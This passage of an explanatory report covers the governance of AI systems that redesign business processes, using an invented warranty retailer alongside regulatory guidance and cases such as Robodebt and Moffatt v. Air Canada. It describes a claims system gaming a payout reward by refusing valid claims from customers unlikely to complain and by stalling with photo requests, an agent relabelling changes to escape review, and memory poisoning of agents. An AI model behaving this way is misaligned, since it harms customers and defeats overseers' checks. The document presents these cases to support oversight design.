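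The retailer also can't tell directly from a log what would happen if it removed a step. Claims that go to the workshop take longest, and skipping the workshop would save time but cause more wrong decisions. De Giacomo and colleagues describe methods that use the timing of events to infer which steps really depend on each other, so that a company can predict the effect of a change before making it. The retailer should still test the change on a random share of customers, and count people from the moment they start the form.

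The manager's approval also depends on understanding the proposal. De Giacomo and colleagues report a study with 50 participants in which a language model explained outcomes of business processes, such as a refused loan. When the model received more information about the process, its explanations seemed more faithful but could be harder to interpret. A longer justification may therefore win approval without helping the manager judge the change.

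The potential gains from letting AI redesign work are larger than those from automating single steps. Dumas and colleagues point out that companies gained only modestly when they first replaced old technology with networked computers and the internet, and gained more when they redesigned the work, for example by letting customers serve themselves online. Their argument rests on this history, and they report no results for redesigns proposed by AI. Language models still omit decisions and misplace steps when they draw a process, so a person should check a model's description of the current process before reading its plan for a new one.

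### Systems that change their own workflow

Dumas and colleagues proposed an architecture in January 2026 for systems that would find, test and apply improvements themselves. It has five layers, shown here with the retailer's claims as an example:

| Layer | What it does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stores event logs, process models and past improvement decisions | Records that phone claims take twice as long as others |
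| Process intelligence | Explains what is happening and predicts the effect of changes | Predicts that sending phones straight to the workshop would save two days |
| Orchestration | Uses agents, fixed rules or both to decide what to do | Adopts the new route for phones |
| Action | Changes cases, sends messages and updates records | Books the workshop and emails the customer |
| Conversational | Lets people and outside agents query and instruct the system | Tells the claims manager about the new route |

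The results of each action return to the data layer, so the system can keep adjusting. Managers set the goals and the boundaries. No layer is specifically responsible for approving changes, although Dumas and colleagues call for research on building verification into process design.

The manifesto by Calvanese and colleagues lists self-modification as one of four capabilities that agents in business processes need. It distinguishes adaptation, which changes how an agent handles one case, from evolution, which changes the process for later cases. For example, an agent adapts when it accepts a video from a customer who can't send a photo, and the process evolves if the agent then adds a video option to the form. Adaptations that work repeatedly become candidates for permanent changes.

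Employees improve their work this way too, but it means an exception can become a rule without anyone deciding that it should. According to the manifesto, evolution therefore requires evidence that a pattern isn't due to noise or bias, an analysis of cause and effect, and a safe way to introduce the change. The manifesto treats several problems as unsolved, including when a person should validate a change, how the agents can tell whether it worked if nobody routinely checks, and how to coordinate linked processes that change at the same time. It also warns that an attacker could lead an agent to adopt unsafe habits by planting false information in its memory.

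The table separates these proposals from what companies already do.

| Form | What it optimises | Who approves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative design | Weight or cost of a part that carries given loads | An engineer, after physical tests | In use |
| Online experiment | A measured rate, such as completed orders | A manager, or software that adopts the winner | Routine |
| Bandit algorithm | The same rate, while the test is running | A manager approves the versions and the measure | Routine |
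| Price and stock software | Expected profit | People set limits, and software decides within them | Routine |
| Redesign by a language model | Time, cost or errors in a process | A process manager | Analysis and simulation are in use; the value of the proposals is unproven |
| Self-modifying workflow | Goals that managers set | Unsettled | Proposed |

### When the measure improves and the process gets worse

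All these methods improve a number that is never exactly what the organisation wants. The usual form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the retailer rewards its warranty system for low payouts. The system makes small random changes to which claims it refuses, and training reinforces the changes that reduce costs. Paying a valid claim costs €150, while refusing it costs nothing if the customer doesn't complain. If one in five customers complains, and the retailer then pays the claim after a €6 review, refusing a valid claim costs an average of 0.2 × €156, or €31.20. Each wrong refusal therefore saves an average of €118.80. Refusing another 100 valid claims a month improves the system's score by €11,880 and brings only 20 more complaints.

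The training will favour refusals where complaints are rarest. If only 5% of customers who write in a second language complain, refusing one of their valid claims costs just €7.80 on average. The system can learn that refusing claims made in short messages with certain spelling mistakes rarely leads to complaints, even though nobody designed it to treat these customers worse and it may have no data on language.

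A limit on refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. Claims close automatically when a requested photo doesn't arrive, so a system rewarded for low payouts can learn to keep requesting photos until the customer gives up. This lowers payouts without raising the refusal rate.

Adding the customer's loss to the score also helps little. A wrong refusal then costs an average of €151.20: €120 for the four in five customers who lose €150, and €31.20 for the retailer's spending on the rest. Paying the claim costs €150, so the correct decision improves the score by only €1.20. It is better to reward the system for decisions that match those of careful employees in a random audit, and only monitor payouts.

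### When one department's saving is another's cost

A change can also improve the right measure for one department but harm the company. Suppose software finds cheaper packaging that saves the warehouse €0.20 on each of 50,000 parcels a month, or €10,000. The share of products that arrive damaged rises by 0.2 percentage points, so 100 more products break each month, at €150 each, or €15,000. The company loses €5,000 a month, but the warehouse's figures improve, and the claims team sees more damage without knowing why.

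The packaging and claims teams may each use software set up to improve that team's own figures. If the claims software responds to the extra damage by becoming stricter, customers bear the cost of damage caused by the cheaper boxes. Before a test begins, someone should list the other teams the change could affect, and the test should measure their costs too. A packaging test should follow each parcel until the customer has had time to complain.

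### When chance looks like success

Suppose the retailer tests 20 new versions of a page, none of which makes any difference, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring its version a success. The chance that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each version has to pass at the 0.25% level. The chance of any false success then falls to about 5%, but each test needs roughly twice as many customers. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false success within a single test. If software checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first result that passes at the 5% level, a version with no real effect will appear to succeed about 19% of the time.

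AI can worsen this by making ideas easy to produce. Suppose one in ten of the ideas that employees propose works, and a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time but wrongly approves 5% of useless ideas. Among 100 ideas, the tests find eight of the ten good ones and approve about 4.5 of the other 90, so 36% of the apparent successes are useless. If a language model supplies 100 ideas of which only two work, about 75% of the apparent successes are useless. Testing each winner again on new customers cuts that share to about 16%. A second test takes another month, but it costs much less than maintaining dozens of changes that do nothing.

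### A model from medical devices

Makers of medical AI face a similar problem, because retraining a model may improve it or make it dangerous. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the maker can then introduce them without applying again.

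The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change specifically enough to test it. The second is a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes. If software will apply some changes automatically, the plan should state this, and the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for such updates.

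One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The maker can release the new version if it has significantly fewer false alarms and the share of real emergencies it detects does not fall by more than a fixed margin.

In a second version of the example, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a planned retraining but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. That also requires a new application.

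The margin in the alarm example is relative to the original device, not the previous version. Suppose the retailer's system is wrong on 1.9% of the claims it decides alone, and each update is allowed to be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the version before it. After ten updates, the error rate could reach 3.9% even though every update passed. If the retailer instead compares each update with the version it launched, the error rate can't exceed 2.1%, apart from sampling error.

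*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), gives similar advice for regulators worldwide. A plan needs a mechanism to stop any change that fails its tests from reaching users, and the maker should monitor the cumulative effect of all changes. Changes must stay within the device's original purpose. The maker will probably need a new authorisation to revise the plan itself.

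### The current state of these plans

The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations*, in August 2025 and kept the same three parts. It makes non-binding recommendations for AI-enabled devices. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, would extend the approach to devices in general. Finalising that draft is among the agency's priorities for 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. IMDRF published its principles on 6 August 2026. Twelve days later, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on sale.

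Few makers have used the plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Research covering 2023 to 2025, reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most makers didn't use one and called this a missed opportunity.

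At least one maker has used this approach to update its software, Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

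In the European Union, a proposed reform of the rules for medical devices would introduce similar plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the plans cover only changes that the maker can foresee when it applies. Makers of the most innovative products often cannot foresee these changes, which may help explain why few makers use the plans. Preparing a plan is also expensive. IMDRF acknowledges that a plan makes the first application more complex and can delay a product's launch.

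These plans are a carefully worked-out model with a short record. The low uptake shows that many companies don't find the plans worthwhile or aren't ready for them, but it doesn't measure whether the plans keep patients safe.

### A change plan for the warranty process

No regulator will review the retailer's plan, so someone who doesn't gain from the changes should approve it. The plan can sort changes into four classes:

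| Class | Examples | Bounds | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Wording of reminder emails; timing of messages | Only texts that an employee has approved; at most two changes a month | Once, in the plan |
| Planned | Retraining on new claims; an update to the supplier's model | Passes the replay of old claims; at most 0.2 percentage points worse than the launch version | The decision owner signs each release |
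| New | A compulsory photo; a new product type; skipping the workshop | A test on 10% of customers, with costs to other teams measured | The decision owner and the affected teams |
| Change of aim | A new reward for the system; new warranty terms; any change to this plan | None set in advance | A senior manager signs, with written reasons |

Changes in the last class need a person's decision because a test can't settle whether to make them. An experiment can show that a stricter system lowers payouts by €50,000 a month, but not whether the retailer should want that. The software must also be unable to move a change into a class with looser checks. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the required checks by relabelling "skip the workshop" as a change to the timing of messages.

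Every decision should carry a version number that identifies the model, its instructions, the rules and the thresholds in force at the time. If an update on 3 March turns out to be faulty, the retailer can find every claim it affected and restore the previous version. Releasing changes one at a time makes the cause of a problem easier to find, but it slows improvement.

The retailer should also let the launch version decide a random 5% of claims, as a comparison group. The monthly audit can show that errors have increased, but it can't separate the effect of the changes from the effect of new products or a bad batch of kettles. Both versions decide claims from the same pool, so a difference between their error rates must come from the changes or from chance.

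Suppose employees recheck 400 claims a month from each version. The second sample takes another 80 hours a month. After six months, the comparison has about a 98% chance of revealing that the changes have doubled the error rate from 1.9% to 3.8%, and about a 70% chance of revealing a rise to 3%. The group also has a drawback for customers, because some of them get an older version that may be worse. If the comparison shows a clear gain, the retailer should start a new group with the current version. It should also keep the original test results as a fixed baseline to prevent a slow decline.

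### Whether a person should approve every change

People who build these systems can reasonably object that requiring approval removes much of the benefit, because it brings back the delay the systems are meant to remove. Suppose a typical improvement is worth €500 a month, and a review takes two hours and delays it by three weeks. The retailer loses about €375 to the delay and €60 in working time, which is mostly waste if the change is just a better reminder email. People asked to approve 50 small changes a month will also stop reading them, just as they do with payments.

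Other changes can do far more damage. A change that makes the system refuse 80 more valid claims a month costs customers €24,000 if it takes two months to discover. At €435 per review, reviewing changes of this kind pays for itself if it stops one such mistake in about 55 changes. Whether review is worth the money therefore depends on how much harm a type of change can do, which is why changes are divided into classes.

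The opposing worry is that small changes add up to a process that nobody understands. The manifesto warns that a self-modifying agent's behaviour may drift far from its original design. Approving each change separately doesn't prevent this, because changes interact. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, and a reviewer who examines the changes one by one checks none of them in combination. For example, a shorter form and a stricter photo check may each work well alone, but together they may leave honest customers with no way to explain a blurry picture.

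The second worry seems stronger for decisions about people's money or rights, but it supports regular reviews of the whole process more than approval of every detail. Every three months, the retailer can ask an employee who made none of the changes to explain ten recent refusals using only the current rules and records. If the employee can't, the retailer should stop all automatic changes until someone can. Each review will take a few days and may force the retailer to reverse changes that improved its figures but that nobody can explain.

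## Assigning responsibility and correcting wrong decisions

If employees can't explain why an automated system recently refused customers' requests, somebody must have the job of finding out, the power to stop the system and the money to repay customers. Many organisations discover that nobody has that job only after a mistake.

### How responsibility scatters

Suppose a customer reports a crack in a €150 coffee machine. The crack began at a moulding flaw, but the system classifies it as impact damage and recommends refusing the claim. An employee agrees, and the customer gets nothing.

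| Who | What they controlled | What they probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | How the model judges cracks, and when it changes | That this machine has a mould flaw |
| The retailer's developer | The threshold, the instructions and the reviewer's screen | How reviewers use the screen on a busy day |
| The process manager | Staffing, targets and the time for each review | That most of the errors reviewers miss are cracks |
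| The reviewer | The decision on this one claim | How often the system is wrong about cracks |

Each party involved in making the decision can truthfully point to someone else. The supplier only sold a recommendation, the developer followed the specification, the manager relied on a trained reviewer, and the reviewer had a queue of claims and a firm recommendation on the screen. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

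### Blame for the person nearest to the failure

When responsibility is unclear, the blame often falls on whoever last handled the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error in its headlines, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

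In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, because her job was to take over in an emergency and she had been looking down before the crash. But she had no control over Uber's software or the decision to disable the automatic braking.

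Elish picked famous accidents and mostly studied how the American press covered them, so her cases can't show how often human operators are blamed when automated systems fail. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its software and its manufacturer. The harm had come to light slowly, which left time to investigate before the press reported it, and the technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong.

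The warranty reviewer is in a worse position than those technicians. The crack is visible in the photos and the reviewer's name is on the refusal, so anyone who looks at the case afterwards will think the reviewer should have noticed. In the planted-error example, reviewers corrected only seven of 23 misjudged cracks. If most reviewers miss an error, disciplining the one who happened to get this claim won't prevent the next error. But a reviewer who had 12 minutes and clear evidence, and approved the refusal without opening the photos, deserves some of the blame.

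### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written largely with autonomous weapons in mind. It is an ethical test and shouldn't be confused with the legal one of meaningful human involvement. It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
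- Tracing: at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The retailer has a warranty process to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones. A system that mistakes mould flaws for impact damage gets the facts wrong. Even a system that interprets every photo correctly is responding to the wrong reasons if it is rewarded for low payouts. A reviewer can't restore control in either case by approving claims one at a time.

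The reviewer also fails the tracing condition, because nobody has told them how often the system is wrong about cracks. The process manager may fail it too. It's quite possible that everyone in the table above understands only one part of the system, which isn't enough to answer for the whole.

The test helps find such gaps, but it doesn't specify how well a system must track the facts. The 2018 paper gives no error rate at which control is lost, so the retailer has to set its own limits. An organisation can also formally satisfy the tracing condition by naming a well-informed manager who has no power to change anything. That manager then becomes the crumple zone instead of someone more junior.

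### The decision owner and the people who check

The decision owner should therefore have powers that match the responsibility. At the retailer this could be the head of warranty claims.

| Role | At the retailer | Powers | Regular information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | Head of warranty claims | Stop the system, reject an update, give reviewers more time | Audit results, catch rate, complaints, upheld appeals |
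| Checking function | An analyst in the compliance team | Block a release until the tests meet the limits | The same results, directly from the people who do the rechecking |
| Internal audit | An auditor, once a year | Read any record and question anyone | Whatever the auditor asks for |
| Board | The directors | Set the limits on what the system may decide; replace the decision owner | A page every three months on errors, repayments and stops |

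The power to stop the system is of little use without a budget for the 1,800 hours a month that employees would need to process its claims manually. A decision owner whose bonus depends on the cost per claim also has an incentive to delay stopping it. The board should approve the money for manual work in advance and judge the owner on wrong decisions as well as on cost.

The analyst who checks the system shouldn't report to the decision owner. The compliance team is a better choice than the finance director, because finance gains from every wrong refusal. A company with 15 employees probably has no compliance team and could pay an outside accountant to check the system for a day every three months.

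The analyst rechecks claims and tests updates, while the internal auditor checks whether the analyst did this, whether anyone acted on the results, and whether the stop mechanism works. If the auditor only rechecks the same claims, nobody will discover that the analyst has stopped checking them.

Extra layers of oversight can also make each person less careful, because more people are involved. An owner may relax because an analyst checks the results, while the analyst assumes that the auditor would have noticed anything serious. The retailer can reduce this risk by recording one person as responsible for each alarm and each release.

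### What banks do

Banks have the most developed version of this arrangement, known as model risk management. They have long relied on statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses, and a wrong model can cost them a great deal of money.

US regulators published their main guidance on model risk management for banks in 2011. It gave top-level responsibility to the board of directors and senior management, and asked banks to review each model at least once a year. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told small banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance.

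The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An analyst who finds 14 wrong refusals but can't delay the next release has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

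Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models, much like the retailer's decision register. Under the guidance, they should consider risks across models as well as within each one, for example when several rely on the same data. Internal audit generally judges whether the checks are rigorous rather than repeating them.

The new guidance is looser than the 2011 version. It puts more weight on the quality of a review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, and it gives the board of directors no specific role. It is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it. It cites supervisory experience but gives no figures on whether banks with stronger checks make fewer bad decisions. An organisation that wants to copy this approach should take the board's role from the 2011 version.

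The guidance leaves a large gap by excluding simple arithmetic, rule-based software without a statistical or economic theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI. If a bank handled warranty claims, the guidance might cover the model that estimates the risk of error, but it would not cover the agent that pays the claims. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the same day, announced that the regulators would ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

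A framework that the OCC (2026) published on 4 November partly fills the gap. It helps US bank examiners assess AI, mainly generative AI and agents. Examiners can classify a system by what happens if it fails and how much it may do on its own, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

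According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI under the framework. They may also report internally on incidents and on what they have done to compensate customers. The law firm stresses that none of this is required.

### What a contract with a supplier can shift

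The retailer can't avoid responsibility towards its customers by buying the system from someone else. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

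Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt also had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. He received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

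The ruling was on a small claim, doesn't bind other courts, and leaves open whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. But the reasoning is hard to fault, and the retailer should expect the same result if its chatbot wrongly tells customers that the warranty excludes water damage.

The supplier may agree in its contract with the retailer to pay for losses that a faulty update causes, though usually only up to a limit. For example, if an update makes the system refuse 80 more valid claims a month, at €150 each, and nobody notices for six months, the retailer owes its customers €72,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €50,000, the retailer pays the other €22,000, plus the cost of finding the 480 customers.

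The retailer still owes the customer a refund and has its own duties under privacy law, whatever the contract provides. The supplier may have separate duties, as the SCHUFA ruling showed for companies that sell scores. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help with a refused claim.

The most valuable contract terms may be those about information. The retailer needs notice of updates, help explaining individual results, access to logs and permission to test the system. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that banks often can't get a supplier's code or data, but still expects them to understand how the product works and compare its results with actual outcomes. Colorado's law will help buyers in the areas it covers. From January 2027, developers must document a system's intended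 uses, its known limitations and how a person can meaningfully review its output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

### What a decision record must contain

To work out who got what wrong, the retailer needs a record that somebody who wasn't there can follow. Darapaneni and colleagues call the ideal record "decision–action lineage". It links the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and their effects, in that order, and includes an entry for every handover between agents.

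This is what the record for the coffee machine might look like:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 20718, coffee machine, €150, bought 2 February 2026 |
| Evidence | Three photos, the receipt and one message, all stored as they were on the day |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 17, warranty terms of January 2026 |
| System's output | Refuse; crack caused by impact; 8% estimated chance of error |
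| Why a person saw it | A person reviews every refusal |
| Reviewer's first decision | Pay (recorded before the recommendation appeared) |
| Reviewer's final decision | Refuse: "crack starts at a dent on the lower edge" |
| Reviewer and time | Employee 7, 14 September 2026, 10:42, after four minutes with all three photos open |
| Action | Claim closed, no payment |
| Notice | Emailed at 10:50, with reasons and a link to appeal |
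| Later events | Appeal on 20 September; workshop finds a mould flaw on 29 September; retailer pays €150 on 30 September |

The record shows that the reviewer was right at first but changed their mind after reading the recommendation, and that the review took a third of the planned time. If the log had contained only "refused by employee 7", readers would have blamed the reviewer for the whole mistake.

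The retailer should store the output, because it may be unable to rerun the model after the supplier withdraws it. It also shouldn't rely on a language model to explain an old decision, because the model can write a plausible reason for almost any refusal, whether or not that reason affected the decision.

The retailer needs a date for deleting its records, because the photos and messages in them are personal data that someone could steal or misuse. Colorado law requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision it covers. Elsewhere, a sensible starting point is to keep them for as long as the customer can sue.

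### Notice, reasons, appeal and repair

Several of the laws described earlier give people a right to an explanation or a review. Even where those laws don't apply, the retailer should tell customers when software played a part in a refusal. Otherwise, customers won't know to suggest that the software misread the photo.

The notice "Your claim doesn't meet our warranty terms" gives no reason for the refusal. A useful version would be: "We refused your claim because photo 2 shows a crack that starts at a dent, which we took as a sign of a fall. If nobody dropped the machine, you can send it to our workshop free of charge." The customer would then know what to dispute and what evidence would help.

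Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, makes the same point about jobs in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant can't do much after learning only that the employer considered "employment information", but one who learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve can check the record or dispute how the employer counted it. Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's score from the organisation's reasons for acting on it, and people need both. Colorado hasn't adopted these proposals as a package.

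The person who decides the appeal shouldn't be the one who refused the claim, and needs better evidence than the first reviewer had. For the retailer, that evidence usually comes from a workshop inspection.

A delayed review can do as much harm as the decision itself. A customer can probably manage without a coffee machine for two weeks, but a suspended seller can't easily go without income. Thornhill suggests protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. The marketplace could, for example, let a seller's existing orders go ahead but hold the money until it has decided.

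When an automated system wrongly refuses a customer's claim for a faulty machine, the retailer should put the customer in the position they would have been in had the claim been accepted. If the customer has already paid someone €60 to fix the machine, the retailer should cover that. It should also correct its own files. Otherwise the wrong refusal may count against the customer's next claim, or end up in the data used to train the next version of the system.

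### Few appeals don't mean few errors

Private health insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme, which covers mainly people over 65, must approve many treatments before they pay for them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, has the figures:

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | |
|---|---|
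| Decisions | 52.8 million |
| Refused fully or partly | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that overturned the refusal fully or partly | 80.7% |

These percentages imply about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 overturned refusals. The insurers reversed about 9% of all their refusals, and nobody formally challenged 3.6 million refusals. Even if only one in ten of those unchallenged refusals was wrong, there would be about as many wrong refusals among them as the insurers overturned on appeal.

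People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so we can't assume that 80.7% of all refusals were wrong. KFF also points out that some of the original requests may simply have lacked the right documents. The data include decisions by people as well as software and can't show whether AI made things better or worse.

The share appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may explain some of the gap, but a twelvefold difference is a good reason not to use the appeal rate to measure quality. Of the few appeals at Kaiser, 51% still succeeded.

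Figures for 2025 come from a different set of reports. According to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests and overturned 67% of the decisions that people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that these figures come from the largest insurers and exclude prescription drugs. Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* notes that insurers have to publish percentages but not the number of requests. The figures therefore don't show that refusals rose from 7.7% to 12% in a year. Appeals are still rare, and they still often succeed.

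A fall in appeals could mean that the retailer's system has improved, or that someone has moved the appeal link to the bottom of the email, where fewer customers notice it. The retailer can find out which only by checking the audit sample.

### From one upheld appeal to similar cases

An upheld appeal shows where to look for more errors. When the workshop finds the mould flaw in the coffee machine, the retailer should search its records for other customers with the same problem. If it finds 140 refusals in six months for the same machine with "impact damage" as the reason, employees can recheck the photos, since they now know what the flaw looks like. That takes 28 hours and costs €840.

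The retailer finds 90 wrong refusals and pays €13,500. If it had relied on complaints, and only one in five of these customers had complained, it would have heard from 18. The other 72 would have paid for a fault that the warranty covers.

The next step is to widen the search until errors become rare. The retailer might check 60 refusals for other machines from the same factory and find 21 errors, so it rechecks all the refusals for those machines. It then checks 60 refusals for machines from another factory and finds one error. The true error rate there could still be as high as 8%, but the retailer can reasonably stop and leave the rest to the monthly audit.

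Not every upheld appeal calls for a search for other affected customers. If a customer wins because they found a lost receipt, the original decision was right on the evidence available. The employee who decides the appeal should record whether the error came from missing evidence, a reviewer's mistake, or a fault in the system or the rules. A fault in the system or the rules should start a search automatically, because the decision owner may prefer not to know how many customers the retailer has to repay.

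### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of correcting individual cases without fixing what caused the errors. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until 2019.

People on benefits in Australia reported their income every two weeks, and their payment for that fortnight depended on it. The tax office recorded each person's earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. Software compared the two and flagged differences. Before the Robodebt scheme, government staff investigated these by hand and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the software divided the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

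A fortnightly average matches actual income only if someone earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year, and the software spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so the software calculates that she was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. It bills her for the A$450 difference over 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

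When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes through private debt collectors.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was needed. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including Terry Carney, ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against these rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so people with the same kind of debt seldom heard of them. An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in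 2018, but the department left the firm's advice as a draft.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was invalid. In 2020 it promised to refund the money.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Australia's Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. It found that ministers and senior officials had failed to act on doubts about the scheme's legality, and that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints. Its 57 recommendations included giving people affected by automated government decisions a clear way to seek a review and an explanation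 in plain language, and allowing independent experts to examine the rules behind those decisions.

The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. Many victims went back to court after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

Robodebt used no AI. Its averaging was simple arithmetic, and the April 2026 US guidance would probably not have covered it. The OCC's approach, which judges a system by what it can do to people, would have made Robodebt one of the highest priorities.

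The case also poses a problem for the tracing condition, because several people understood what the software did, but nobody who knew about the legal doubts was both able and willing to stop the scheme. The retailer should therefore send legal warnings and upheld appeals to the checking function and the board as well as to the decision owner, who may have promised savings that depend on the system.

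The scheme assumed that people who didn't answer owed the money, when many had moved house or couldn't get payslips from a former employer. Similarly, though on a small scale, the retailer's 14-day timer closes the claim of a customer who hasn't sent a photo.

The same kind of failure would probably take longer to find with AI. Anyone who saw the averaging rule could work through an example and see the flaw, as tribunal members did. If a model has learned to mistake mould flaws for impact damage, there is no such rule to read, so the retailer would have to discover the pattern from its audits, its workshop and customer complaints.
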